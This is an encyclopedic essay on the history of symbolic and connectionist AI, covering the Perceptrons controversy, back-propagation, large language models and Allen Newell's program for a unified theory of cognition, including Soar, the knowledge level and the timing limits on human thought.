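# Symbolic and connectionist AI, and the search for a unified theory of cognition

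## Two ways to build a thinking machine, and how researchers divided over them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what minds do, and cognitive science is the study of how minds do it. Since the 1950s, the two fields have shared two rival ideas about how thinking works. In symbolic AI, a machine stores symbols, combines them into larger structures and changes those structures by explicit processes. A chess program, for example, can store a list of pieces and their squares and apply the rules of the game to that list to work out new positions. In connectionism, the machine is a network of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, that pass numerical signals to one another over weighted connections. This machine, called a connectionist network or neural network, learns by adjusting the weights.

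Researchers have used both kinds of machine as engineering and as theories of the human mind, and each camp has criticized the other's machines for decades. Symbolic programs can follow a long chain of reasoning without error, but people have to supply the rules, and nobody has managed to write down all the rules for recognizing faces or speech. Networks learn from examples and tolerate noise, but critics have doubted that they can handle thoughts with an internal structure. Some researchers wanted to combine the two. Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who built early symbol systems, called for a unified theory of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms would account for all of cognition, including perception and action. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also wanted to combine the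 two kinds of machine, but thought the search for a single unifying theory was part of the problem. He is usually blamed for ending early research on neural networks.

### One small problem, solved twice

A machine takes input from two switches, each on or off. It has to output 1 if exactly one of them is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

A symbol system can solve it with production rules, which are if-then rules that act when their condition matches the contents of working memory. Working memory is a small store of what the system is currently using. Suppose it holds "left switch: on" and "right switch: off". One rule is "IF the left switch is in state x, and the right switch is in state y, and x differs from y, THEN write 1". A companion rule writes 0 when x and y are the same. The machine compares the conditions with working memory, substitutes "on" for x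 and "off" for y, finds that they differ, and writes 1. Keeping track of which value fills which place is called variable binding. Without the wording about switches, the same rule could also tell whether two colors or two surnames differ, but somebody had to think of the rule first.

The network version starts from a single threshold unit, which multiplies each input (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, it outputs 1 whenever at least one switch is on. Raising the threshold to 1.5 makes it output 1 only when both are on.

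No setting of the weights makes it compute exclusive-or. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The four cases make four demands:

- Both off: the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
- Left on only: *a* must exceed *t*.
- Right on only: *b* must exceed *t*.
- Both on: the unit must stay silent, so *a* + *b* must not exceed *t*.

If *a* and *b* each exceed *t*, their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t* because *t* is not negative. The sum therefore exceeds the threshold, and the last requirement fails. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square. A threshold unit outputs 1 only on one side of a straight line, but exclusive-or is 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two. Functions whose 1s and 0s a straight line can separate are called linearly separable, and exclusive-or is not one of them.

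Two intermediate units fix this. With the weights and thresholds just given, an "either" unit fires when at least one switch is on, and a "both" unit fires when both are. The output unit gives the "either" signal a weight of 1 and the "both" signal a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Left | Right | "Either" unit | "Both" unit | Total at output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
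| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives an even smaller solution, with one intermediate unit and direct connections from the switches to the output. Neither network contains an explicit statement of the idea "differs from", only numbers that work only for these two switches. A reader can still say what each intermediate unit stands for, because a person chose the weights. Networks that learn their own weights mostly develop distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

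### How networks learn, and what a language model is

The oldest learning rules work by correcting errors. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule raises the weights on whichever inputs were on. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, the rule lowers them. Suppose both weights start at 0, the threshold is 0.5, each correction changes a weight by 1, and the unit should fire when at least one switch is on. The unit fails to fire for the left switch alone, so the left weight rises to 1. It also fails to fire for the right switch alone, so the right weight rises to 1, and the unit has learned the task. If the task is exclusive-or instead, the weights rise to 1 and 1 as before, but turning both switches on gives a total of 2, so the unit fires wrongly and both weights drop back to 0. This cycle repeats for as long as training continues. Around 1960, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at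 Cornell University, showed that a rule of this kind always finds working weights after finitely many corrections, if such weights exist.

Layered networks are harder to train, because a wrong output does not reveal which of the earlier weights caused the error. To solve this problem with back-propagation, the designer replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight produces a tiny change in the error. Working back from the output layer, the training program uses calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, though others had found it earlier. In one demonstration from that period, a small network learned exclusive-or. The mathematician Seymour Papert (1988) pointed out in *One AI or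 Many?* that this took 2,232 rounds of training, and he wondered whether to be impressed that the network learned at all or by how laboriously it did so.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a very large network trained with the same method to predict the next piece of a text. Software cuts the text into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Through many layers, the network combines each list with those of the pieces before it, then gives a probability for every piece that could come next. Over an enormous amount of text, training compares this prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, people's judgments, and problems whose answers a program can check, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. To write, the model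 produces one piece, adds it to the text and runs again. The input and output are symbols, but no one wrote rules for the processing that connects them. In a 2017 interview, Hinton argued that the words going in and coming out had misled symbolic researchers about how that processing works. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes him as saying that "what's in between is nothing like a string of words."

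### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The boldest claim on the other side came from Newell and Herbert Simon, also of Carnegie Mellon. Newell and Simon (1975), in their Turing Award lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed the following year, tried to say exactly what a symbol is. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Over time it produces an evolving collection of expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. Newell and Simon added that a symbol may designate any expression, that expressions last until something changes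 them, and that there is essentially no limit on how many the system can hold. They acknowledged that ordinary general-purpose computers come very close to this description.

Newell and Simon hypothesized that systems of this kind have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." The claim of necessity is that every generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. The claim of sufficiency is that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. They took general intelligent action to have the same scope as human action, so that in any real situation the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

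Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short qualitative laws that guide what scientists look for. The comparison with germ theory is awkward. Germ theory still holds even though many diseases are not caused by germs, as Newell and Simon noted, whereas a single generally intelligent system without symbols would disprove the claim that symbols are necessary for general intelligence.

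An intelligent neural network could hardly refute the sufficiency half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, because nearly all neural networks run as programs on ordinary computers, which are physical symbol systems. It could threaten the necessity half, depending on what researchers find "on analysis". Newell and Simon would be right about necessity if the network's lists of numbers turned out to be combined, stored and used like symbols, and wrong if the numbers worked in some other way.

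Newell and Simon's evidence included programs that solved problems and simulations that matched how people solved them. They also cited what they called negative evidence, "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. Twenty years earlier, a competing approach had attracted funding and a good deal of press coverage.

### One field becomes two

The threshold unit goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed how a net of idealized nerve cells could carry out the operations of formal logic. Both camps could claim their paper as an ancestor, since it dealt with both neurons and logic. It became part of cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines, in which researchers built devices that adjusted themselves according to their errors. In 1949 the neuropsychologist Donald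 Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly activates another. In 1951 Minsky, then a student, built a network machine that could learn.

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, who organized the workshop, later wrote that he invented the term partly to escape the association with cybernetics. That same year, Newell and Simon had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which searched selectively for proofs in formal logic. These researchers thought the program was the right level at which to study thinking, and they left the underlying hardware, whether cells or circuits, to others.

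Rosenblatt instead modelled his machine on the brain. From 1957, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, he developed the perceptron, which learned to sort images. In its hardware version, the Mark I, 400 light sensors fed a layer of units, and electric motors turned the dials that stored the weights. *The New York Times* reported in 1958 that the finished machine would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. Rosenblatt later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Other groups also built network machines, including Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute.

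Rosenblatt and Minsky had attended the same New York high school, and in the late 1950s and early 1960s their quarrels at conferences were well known and entertained audiences. Olazaran interviewed many of the participants in 1989 and found their memories still bitter. The dispute was also about money. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers wanted funds for bigger machines though their work seemed to be going nowhere, and that this was when he and Papert set out to establish what such machines could do in principle. Papert admitted there was "some hostility" in the energy behind the work. They began around 1963 and published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

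### What *Perceptrons* proved

The machine in *Perceptrons* has a grid of input points, called the retina, and a layer of intermediate units, each permanently wired to some of the points. An output unit takes a weighted vote of the intermediate units, and only the weights are learned. Minsky and Papert asked which properties of a whole picture the machine can detect if each intermediate unit is connected to only a small part of it.

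A small perceptron can tell triangles from squares. Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even, is as hard as a problem can be for a perceptron, because at least one intermediate unit must be connected to every point on the retina. The computation is then not local at all. Exclusive-or is parity for a retina of two points. Connectedness, the problem of deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, is nearly as hard. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units need connections to many hundreds of points, and the number grows with the grid.

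One version of the connectedness proof assumes that each intermediate unit receives signals only from inside a small circle. It uses a long figure in separate pieces, which a change at either end alone would connect, but changes at both ends would leave in pieces. No circle is wide enough to cover both ends. For the machine to classify each single change correctly, the units near the left end must push the total over the threshold when that end changes, and the units near the right end must do the same when theirs changes. When both ends change, the two pushes add up, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same argument as the one about the two switches, with the ends of the figure in place of the switches. Minsky and Papert also showed that an ordinary serial computer can settle connectedness with very little memory. One simple program finds a black point,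 erases everything connected to it, and checks whether any black remains.

Nobody disputes these theorems, but they did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. For those, Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and in the same passage they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Cardon and colleagues write that the book demonstrated that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or, but it demonstrated this only for single-layer networks. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of one layer, adding that intermediate units remove the limit but that no one knew how to train them.

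David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied differently in a 1970 review of *Perceptrons*. He pointed out that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and that hardly anyone can tell by eye which of the two tangled patterns on the book's cover is connected. Failing where people fail may even count in favor of a model of human perception. This is a fair answer on parity, but it did not address the more important objection, the lack of a training method.

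### Did one book end network research?

The dates do not fit well with the familiar account that Minsky and Papert proved neural networks useless in 1969 and the field died for some fifteen years. By 1969 Widrow's group had spent several years applying its learning rule to antennas and telephone lines. Rosen's group had dropped networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and turned to a robot controlled by symbolic methods. In 1962 Rosenblatt had listed fifteen open problems with perceptrons, including separating a figure from its background, which is close to the connectedness problem.

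Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. One named Tobermory, meant to see, hear and speak, filled a large room at Cornell in the years before Rosenblatt's death in a boating accident in 1971. But there was never enough money to build on the scale Rosenblatt wanted. Two former officials of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that their agency rarely backed large projects, and one thought Rosenblatt could not attract more money because the work seemed unlikely to have major practical uses. Federal science funding also grew more slowly from about 1965. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency had much more to spend, but its money went elsewhere. Between 1964 and 1974, the symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received three quarters of what that agency and the Air Force spent on AI, according to a figure that Cardon and colleagues take from the sociologist James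 Fleck.

The field was already in trouble when *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, but the book's main arguments had circulated since the early 1960s, and network researchers of the time confirmed to Olazaran that these had done damage well before publication. Minsky and Papert, who both had a stake in the book's reputation, later described its effect differently. In 1981 Minsky still took credit for ending the research, telling a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when networks were back in fashion, Papert was protesting that more than half of the book consisted of favorable results, and that researchers looking for one universal mechanism had misread its analysis of particular tasks as a rejection of the whole approach.

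In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to read the book as a refutation of networks because symbolic AI was winning, with its own laboratories, funders and authority. In the usual account, symbolic AI won because the book had refuted networks. The thesis behind the article draws on interviews, letters and the published record, and treats the affair as a controversy that participants closed by gathering allies. The conclusion calls for some caution, because Olazaran takes from the sociology of science the premise that evidence alone never closes a dispute, and so could be expected to find that it did not close this one. The chronology does not depend on that premise, and neither does the gap between what the theorems covered and what people took them to show.

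Network research also lacked a good way to train networks with several layers, though both sides knew these could compute far more than networks with one. Slow computers do not explain the delay. Papert remarked that the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small machines and could have run in 1970. With more people working on the problem, someone would probably have made back-propagation practical sooner, though this is a guess. Symbolic AI also struggled in the 1970s, when its promised translators and robots had not appeared, so a network group with better luck in 1969 would still have had a difficult decade.

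### Symbols in power, and the return of networks

Symbolic AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 600. Companies formed to sell such systems but collapsed toward the end of the decade, partly because the programs ran on special computers that were too expensive, and partly because the work of writing down every subtlety of a skill as a rule never ended.

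Meanwhile, psychologists, physicists and a few computer scientists had taken up neural networks. In 1986 a group around Rumelhart, Hinton and the psychologist James McClelland published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, with back-propagation as the centerpiece. They wanted a rival account of the mind as well as a new engineering tool, and wrote that "the currency of our system is not symbols but excitation and inhibition." One chapter described a network that learned English past tenses without any rules. Defenders of symbols replied that networks cannot explain why thoughts come in structured families, and this became the field's central philosophical dispute. Papert objected on more practical grounds that the new networks had solved only toy problems, and he and Minsky expected them to "scale very badly".

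For a long time that looked right. Yann LeCun trained a network to read handwritten zip codes in 1989, and banks later used such networks to check the amounts on checks, but from about 1995 journals and conferences lost interest in neural networks. Rival methods came with mathematical guarantees. Their error, plotted against their settings, forms a single bowl (a convex shape), so training always reaches the bottom. The error of a layered network has many valleys, and training may stop in a poor one. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that fellow researchers had to force themselves to have lunch with LeCun.

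Neural networks improved as the scale of training grew. LeCun's zip-code work used 9,298 digits, while the ImageNet contest of 2012 used 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. By then, graphics processors had made training up to 70 times faster. A computer vision researcher recalled that a network from Hinton's group cut the error rate at that contest to about 17 percent, compared with about 27 for the best competitors. Asked whether the winning models differed fundamentally from those of the 1980s, LeCun reportedly said that they were exactly the same. Papert and Minsky's forecast was therefore wrong about scaling, which they had thought was the networks' weakest point. Neural networks soon brought similar gains in speech and translation, and large language models grew out of that work.

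Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the split. They searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for terms typical of each camp, such as "expert system" and "theorem prover" for symbolic AI and "perceptron" and "deep learning" for connectionism. They found 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 connectionist publications, and compared how many works each group cited from 1935 to 2005. Connectionist work led in the cybernetic years, symbolic work led from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work led again after that. They also took the 100 authors most cited in papers mentioning "artificial intelligence" and linked those who were regularly cited together. An algorithm sorted the resulting network into two clusters, one with Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart and the other with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon.

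The division is clearly real, but the counts need some interpretation. The connectionist lead returns in the mid-1990s, just when the network researchers the team interviewed remember being shut out. The search terms probably caught many engineers who used small networks as a tool and had no stake in theories of mind. The symbolic cluster also includes Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two philosophers famous for attacking symbolic AI. Being cited together shows that people took part in the same conversation, not that they agreed.

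Some of the sharpest quarrels were within the camps. In the 1970s Roger Schank, who wrote programs to understand stories, apparently coined the labels "neat" and "scruffy" for two groups that both wrote symbolic programs. Neats, with McCarthy as the model, wanted programs built on clear principles, preferably logic. Scruffies such as Schank tried whatever seemed to work and tidied up later, if at all. The meanings of the labels have since shifted. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their standard textbook of a "victory of the neats", meaning the spread of rigorous statistical methods, and in the 2020 edition they suggested that deep learning might be a comeback for the scruffies. In a 1990 essay Minsky, a scruffy by temperament, set neat and scruffy beside symbolic and connectionist and called for both kinds of machine.

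In *Looking back, looking ahead* (2021), the AI researcher Ashok Goel complained that the names "symbolic" and "connectionist" are misleading too. In Goel's view, symbolists care about knowledge and its use in reasoning, with symbols only as the means, while connectionists care about learning from data with little built-in knowledge, by whatever algorithm. Each side then attacks a caricature of the other, either rule-based expert systems or back-propagation, and many of the arguments repeat those of the 1980s. The two sides can even disagree about which kind of machine they are looking at. A connectionist sees an image network as having started with no knowledge, but a symbolist sees that its designer built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, combined trained networks with an explicit search through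 possible moves, and people still argued over which half deserved the credit.

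## Newell's case for one theory of the whole mind

Newell's call for a unified theory began as a complaint about psychology. In 1972 he commented on the papers at a Carnegie Mellon symposium, where the speakers included some of the experimenters he most admired. He liked every paper but could not see how they would ever combine into a single theory. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) asked the audience to suppose that each speaker went on writing equally good papers until retirement. He asked whether psychology would then have a theory equal to the complexity of people, or whether psychologists would be asking for another thirty years of papers. The comments were published in 1973, and psychologists still cite them.

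### A game psychology was losing

Newell started with a list of 59 phenomena, which he wrote down in a few minutes. Each was an effect that one experimenter had discovered and others had then explored, running many experiments on what made it stronger or weaker. For example, people can tell at a glance how many dots are on a card if there are only a few (psychologists call this subitizing), and they remember the last words of a list better than the middle ones.

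Newell then listed 24 oppositions, the either-or questions that psychologists used to make sense of the effects. They asked, for example, whether the mind works on several things at once or one at a time, whether there is one memory or a short-term and a long-term one, and whether mental images are continuous or consist of discrete symbols. Newell compared this style of research to the parlor game in which players identify an object by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can pick out one object from 2²⁰, a little over a million, but only if each answer stays settled. Newell thought that in psychology "clarity is never achieved". Researchers tired of an issue or drifted away from it, and the issues piled up.

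His example was an experiment on listening. A person hears two short series of digits at the same time, one in each ear. Repeating all the digits from the left ear and then all those from the right is easier than repeating them pair by pair in the order they arrived. Donald Broadbent, who had studied the effect 18 years earlier, explained it by the time it takes to switch attention between ears. With three digits in each ear, reporting ear by ear takes one switch, and reporting pair by pair takes five. Hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, *Science* arrived with another explanation, by Arthur Wingfield and Dennis Byrnes, that did not depend on switching attention. They proposed that each digit fades while it is held in memory, and that the order of report matters only because it changes how long each digit is held.

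A simplified calculation shows how that could work, and why it was unlikely to end the argument. Suppose three pairs of digits arrive half a second apart, and the listener then says one digit every half second, starting half a second after the last pair. If the listener reports ear by ear, the left-ear digits each wait 1.5 seconds and the right-ear digits each wait 3. If the listener reports pair by pair, the waits are 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3 seconds. The average is 2.25 seconds either way. Decay therefore favors reporting ear by ear only if memory fades fast at first and slowly later, so that recall gains more from the shorter waits than it loses from the longer ones. The result would change again if the listener silently rehearsed the digits while waiting. Newell declined to judge whether Wingfield and Byrnes were right, and was confident only that their article would not settle the issue.

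### Why the answers did not add up

Newell's diagnosis starts from the fact that people can do the same task in different ways. To predict what someone will do, a psychologist needs to know the person's goals, the structure of the task, and the fixed machinery of the person's mind. These determine which methods the person can use, and the method used determines the behavior. An experimenter who does not know the method cannot interpret the data, so Newell's first rule was to find out which method each subject is using.

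His other rule was never to average over different methods. If ten people each learn the meaning of a foreign word all at once, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on up to the tenth, their average score rises by ten percentage points a trial, as if each person had learned gradually.

In two studies from the symposium, pooled data could have misled the researchers. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had studied mental rotation, in which people seem to turn an image in the mind before judging it, so that larger angles take longer. Response time rose with the angle along a curve in some of their data and along a straight line in others. Cooper and Shepard themselves noted that the straight line came from averaging over different starting positions. Newell remarked that if they had collected only those data, they would have had a lovely regularity and the wrong idea of its cause.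 David Klahr, in a study of subitizing, found that each extra dot added 66 milliseconds to the response. When he kept only the trials in which one subject's eyes had not moved, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

These careful experimenters had drawn flow diagrams of the steps involved, but Newell objected that the diagrams left out what he called the control structure, the part of a system that decides which operation comes next. A programming language has basic operations, such as adding two numbers or storing a result, and rules for ordering, repeating and choosing between them. Nobody can work out what the machine will do from the operations alone. Newell's main example was the memory model that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin had published in 1968, one of the most influential in psychology. It described the memory stores precisely, but Atkinson and Shiffrin had to make up a separate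 control process for every task. As long as theorists could do that, somebody could always suggest a new method that subjects might have used in an old experiment, and no result would ever be final.

The way psychologists connected their results was a separate problem. Papers usually cited each other's results as one-line summaries, such as "there are two memory stores", without the numbers or the conditions. Newell wanted anyone who challenged one result to show that the new explanation also fit a substantial part of the others.

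### Three remedies

Newell's first proposal was to build complete models, meaning programs that do the experimental task and include a control structure. He knew of only one serious model of human control at the time, the production system, a program made of production rules. The best example at the symposium was work by William Chase and Simon on chess masters, who can reconstruct a position after a brief look because they recognize familiar groups of pieces. Simon was also developing a program that did the memory task. But Newell thought the work fell short because it explained why masters remember positions but not why they play better. One natural explanation is that each familiar pattern brings a good move to mind, and Newell wanted somebody to write a program that worked this way and see how well it played.

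His second proposal was to explain all of one complicated task. Newell liked a 1969 thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time to move a digit into memory. He measured each one in a separate small experiment instead of adjusting them until the model matched the multiplication times. The model's success was informative because it could have failed to match those times.

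The third proposal was to keep the small experiments but write one program that could read the instructions for each and carry it out. Another version would be a program that could take a standard intelligence test. This proposal became the unified theory. Twenty separate models of twenty experiments can rest on conflicting assumptions about memory without anyone noticing. If one program does all twenty, a change to its memory that improves the fit to one experiment may ruin the fit to the other nineteen.

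Newell had another reason to expect this to work. He spent half his time in AI, where new programs tended to do everything their predecessors did and more, so progress accumulated. He ended by hoping all would be well by 1992, which he picked as his likely retirement date, but he died in July of that year.

### What a unified theory has to cover

*In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's career by his collaborators John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, says that a single question, the nature of the mind, occupied him from 1954, when he heard a talk on a program that recognized patterns. But his plan for a unified theory also owed something to a side project. From 1974, he worked with two former students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, at Xerox's research laboratory, predicting how long people would take to do things on a computer. The laboratory wanted times for whole tasks, including looking,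 deciding and typing. Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) calls this work a step toward the unified theory, because whole tasks required a broad model. Newell also came to believe that psychology already had enough data to determine much of the mind's structure.

Newell made the full case in his 1987 Harvard lectures and his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He wanted a single set of mechanisms because a person has a single mind. "It is one mind that minds them all," he wrote. He argued almost entirely by example, using Soar, an architecture he had built with Laird and Rosenbloom that solves problems with production rules. According to *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992), the book applies Soar to quick reactions, typing, memory, skill learning, logic puzzles, sentence comprehension and a stage in children's development. Newell admitted that the treatments varied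 in depth and adequacy.

What all these tasks have in common is the cognitive architecture, the fixed part of the mind, which stays the same while knowledge and goals change. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, compared it to the hardware of a computer, which can run any number of programs. Almost every human act uses perception, memory, choice and movement together, so a theory of memory alone has to treat everything else as background. They also listed what an architecture has to support. The 1990 book has thirteen criteria, the first ten of which are essentially theirs:

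1. Behave flexibly, depending on the environment.
2. Behave adaptively, in pursuit of goals.
3. Operate in real time.
4. Cope with a rich, detailed environment, which means perceiving a great deal of changing detail, using vast amounts of knowledge, and controlling a body that can move in many ways.
5. Use symbols and abstractions.
6. Use language, both natural and artificial.
7. Learn from the environment and from experience.
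8. Acquire abilities through development.
9. Live autonomously within a social community.
10. Have self-awareness and a sense of self.
11. Be realizable as a neural system.
12. Be constructible by the growth of an embryo.
13. Arise through evolution.

Any general-purpose computer can meet the first criterion, given the right program, so it does little to distinguish the human mind from other machines. The difficulty is meeting several criteria at once. A system that checks its facts one by one, for instance, gets slower with every fact it learns, so vast knowledge conflicts with acting in real time. Learning also has to keep pace with experience. Newell and colleagues compared experience to water running into a bathtub from a tap that nobody can turn off, which leaves no quiet period for processing it. Newell complained that psychologists who proposed strict limits on short-term memory never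 showed that a person with those limits could still function intelligently.

The list has weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledged. They could not say what self-awareness contributes, or whether using symbols and using language are one requirement or two. The criteria also mostly concern abilities, and a machine could in principle have all of these abilities yet work nothing like a person. A psychological theory must also match human response times and mistakes.

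Newell did not want everyone to adopt Soar. He thought the field could have any number of theories, provided that each one tried to cover the whole mind. Cognitive science was "not ready yet for a single theory", he wrote, and needed several attempts. Gunzelmann's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a symposium introduction for the 25th anniversary of Newell's book of the same name, explains that Newell thought comparing complete models would drive progress.

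### Levels of description

Newell also thought that a theory of the mind had to cover several levels of description, because a computer can be described as currents and voltages, as circuits that combine ones and zeros, or as a program that manipulates symbols. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), an address that a journal published in fuller form in 1982, defines a level by the medium that the system processes, the components that do the processing, the rules for putting components together, and the laws that determine how the whole behaves. At the symbol level, the medium consists of symbols and expressions, and the components are memories and operations. A programmer can work at this level without knowing any electronics, even though the electronics produce everything the program does.

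Newell proposed another level directly above the symbol level, the knowledge level. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. The level's medium is knowledge, and its one law of behavior is the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People use this level constantly. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to turn up, even if we have no idea how her brain stores the address.

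How an agent stores its knowledge belongs to the symbol level, and it can greatly affect how hard a problem is to solve. In a puzzle that Newell liked, someone cuts two opposite corners off a checkerboard and asks whether dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the rest. Trying the arrangements one by one is impractical. But opposite corners have the same color, so 30 squares of one color remain and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Both approaches start from the same facts about boards and dominoes but represent them differently.

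Newell himself said that the knowledge level is only an approximation. The principle of rationality may not determine an action when two goals conflict, and it cannot explain mistakes. Newell gave the example of asking someone, "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" Any answer lies at a lower level, in how memory and attention work. On this view, much of psychology is the study of how the architecture fails to apply a person's knowledge perfectly to their goals.

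David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT who studied vision, independently arrived at a similar scheme. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he distinguished three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system codes its input and output, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. His example was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which suits shopping because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. The algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry. Metal wheels or a chip could implement that same algorithm.

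Newell's knowledge and symbol levels roughly match Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, but the two schemes suggest different ways of doing research. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), which still had four levels, described them as "nearly independent", since the problem determines what to compute and the available hardware determines the mechanisms. That encourages a vision scientist to work out the problem first and leave the nerve cells for later. Newell agreed that levels can be studied separately, but he wanted one theory to connect them, and he thought the speed of neurons already ruled out many accounts of how people think.

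### How much thinking fits into a second

In the 1990 book Newell sorted human activity by how long it takes. Each step up the scale is about ten times longer than the one below, because it takes several operations in sequence at one level to make a single operation at the next. The steps fall into four main bands:

| Band | Rough duration | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | up to about 10 milliseconds | a neuron fires (about 1 millisecond); a small circuit of neurons does something useful (about 10) |
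| Cognitive | a tenth of a second to 10 seconds | one elementary choice (about 100 milliseconds); a simple response (about 1 second); a small task such as correcting a word on a screen (about 10 seconds) |
| Rational | minutes to hours | working through a problem or planning a day |
| Social | days to months | learning a trade, or working with other people |

The speed of the lower bands tightly limits how much the upper ones can do in a given time. A neural circuit needs about 10 milliseconds to act, so at most 100 circuit steps can follow one another in a second. Card, Moran and Newell estimated in 1983 that perceiving something takes about 100 milliseconds and a small movement about 70, which leaves about 830 milliseconds, or some 80 circuit steps, for everything in between. They also estimated that a single step of thought takes about 70 milliseconds, so a one-second act has room for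 about twelve. Computers of the time could carry out a million or more instructions in sequence in a second.

This limit rules out whole classes of theory. Suppose a reader knows 30,000 words and recognizes a printed word by comparing it with them one at a time, at 10 milliseconds a comparison. A full search would take 300 seconds, but a reader needs well under one. The brain must therefore search its memory in parallel, with very many circuits working at once. For Klahr's dots, 25 milliseconds leaves time for only two or three circuit steps per dot, so whatever people do with each extra dot must be very simple or overlap with what they do for the others.

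The figures are rough, but the argument does not need exact ones. If a circuit took 5 milliseconds, the limit would still be only 200 steps. The limit applies to steps in sequence and does not restrict how much the brain can do at the same time. Newell concluded that the mind finds relevant knowledge by parallel recognition and uses its few sequential steps to decide what to do with it. The connectionists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had used the same hundred-step limit in 1982 to argue for networks of simple units. The speed of neurons is evidence against programs that need many sequential steps, but it leaves open whether the parallel part consists of rules or of weighted connections.

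The bands also explain where to look for the architecture. Given an hour, a person can try another method, make notes or ask somebody, so behavior depends mostly on knowledge and goals. Half a second is too short for any of these, so the effects of the fixed architecture are easier to see. This is why Newell cared so much about small differences in response time. But John Anderson, whose own architecture is one of Soar's main rivals, pointed out in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002) that psychologists measure effects of about ten milliseconds, whereas learning that matters in school takes tens of hours. He thought that models of cognition could help to bridge the gap.

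### Smaller theories, and the fate of the grand ones

Simon, Newell's closest colleague, did not fully accept his diagnosis. Six years after Newell's talk, at another Carnegie Mellon symposium, Simon said that the papers on speech showed a way to win at twenty questions. In 1974, for example, he had pooled several memory experiments to estimate how many familiar units a person can hold at once, without modeling the rest of the mind. He went on writing separate programs for separate abilities, including one for perception and memory and others for scientific discovery. Simon wrote in his memoir that his and Newell's research had diverged, without a quarrel, because they had made "different bets" about which work would yield the most.

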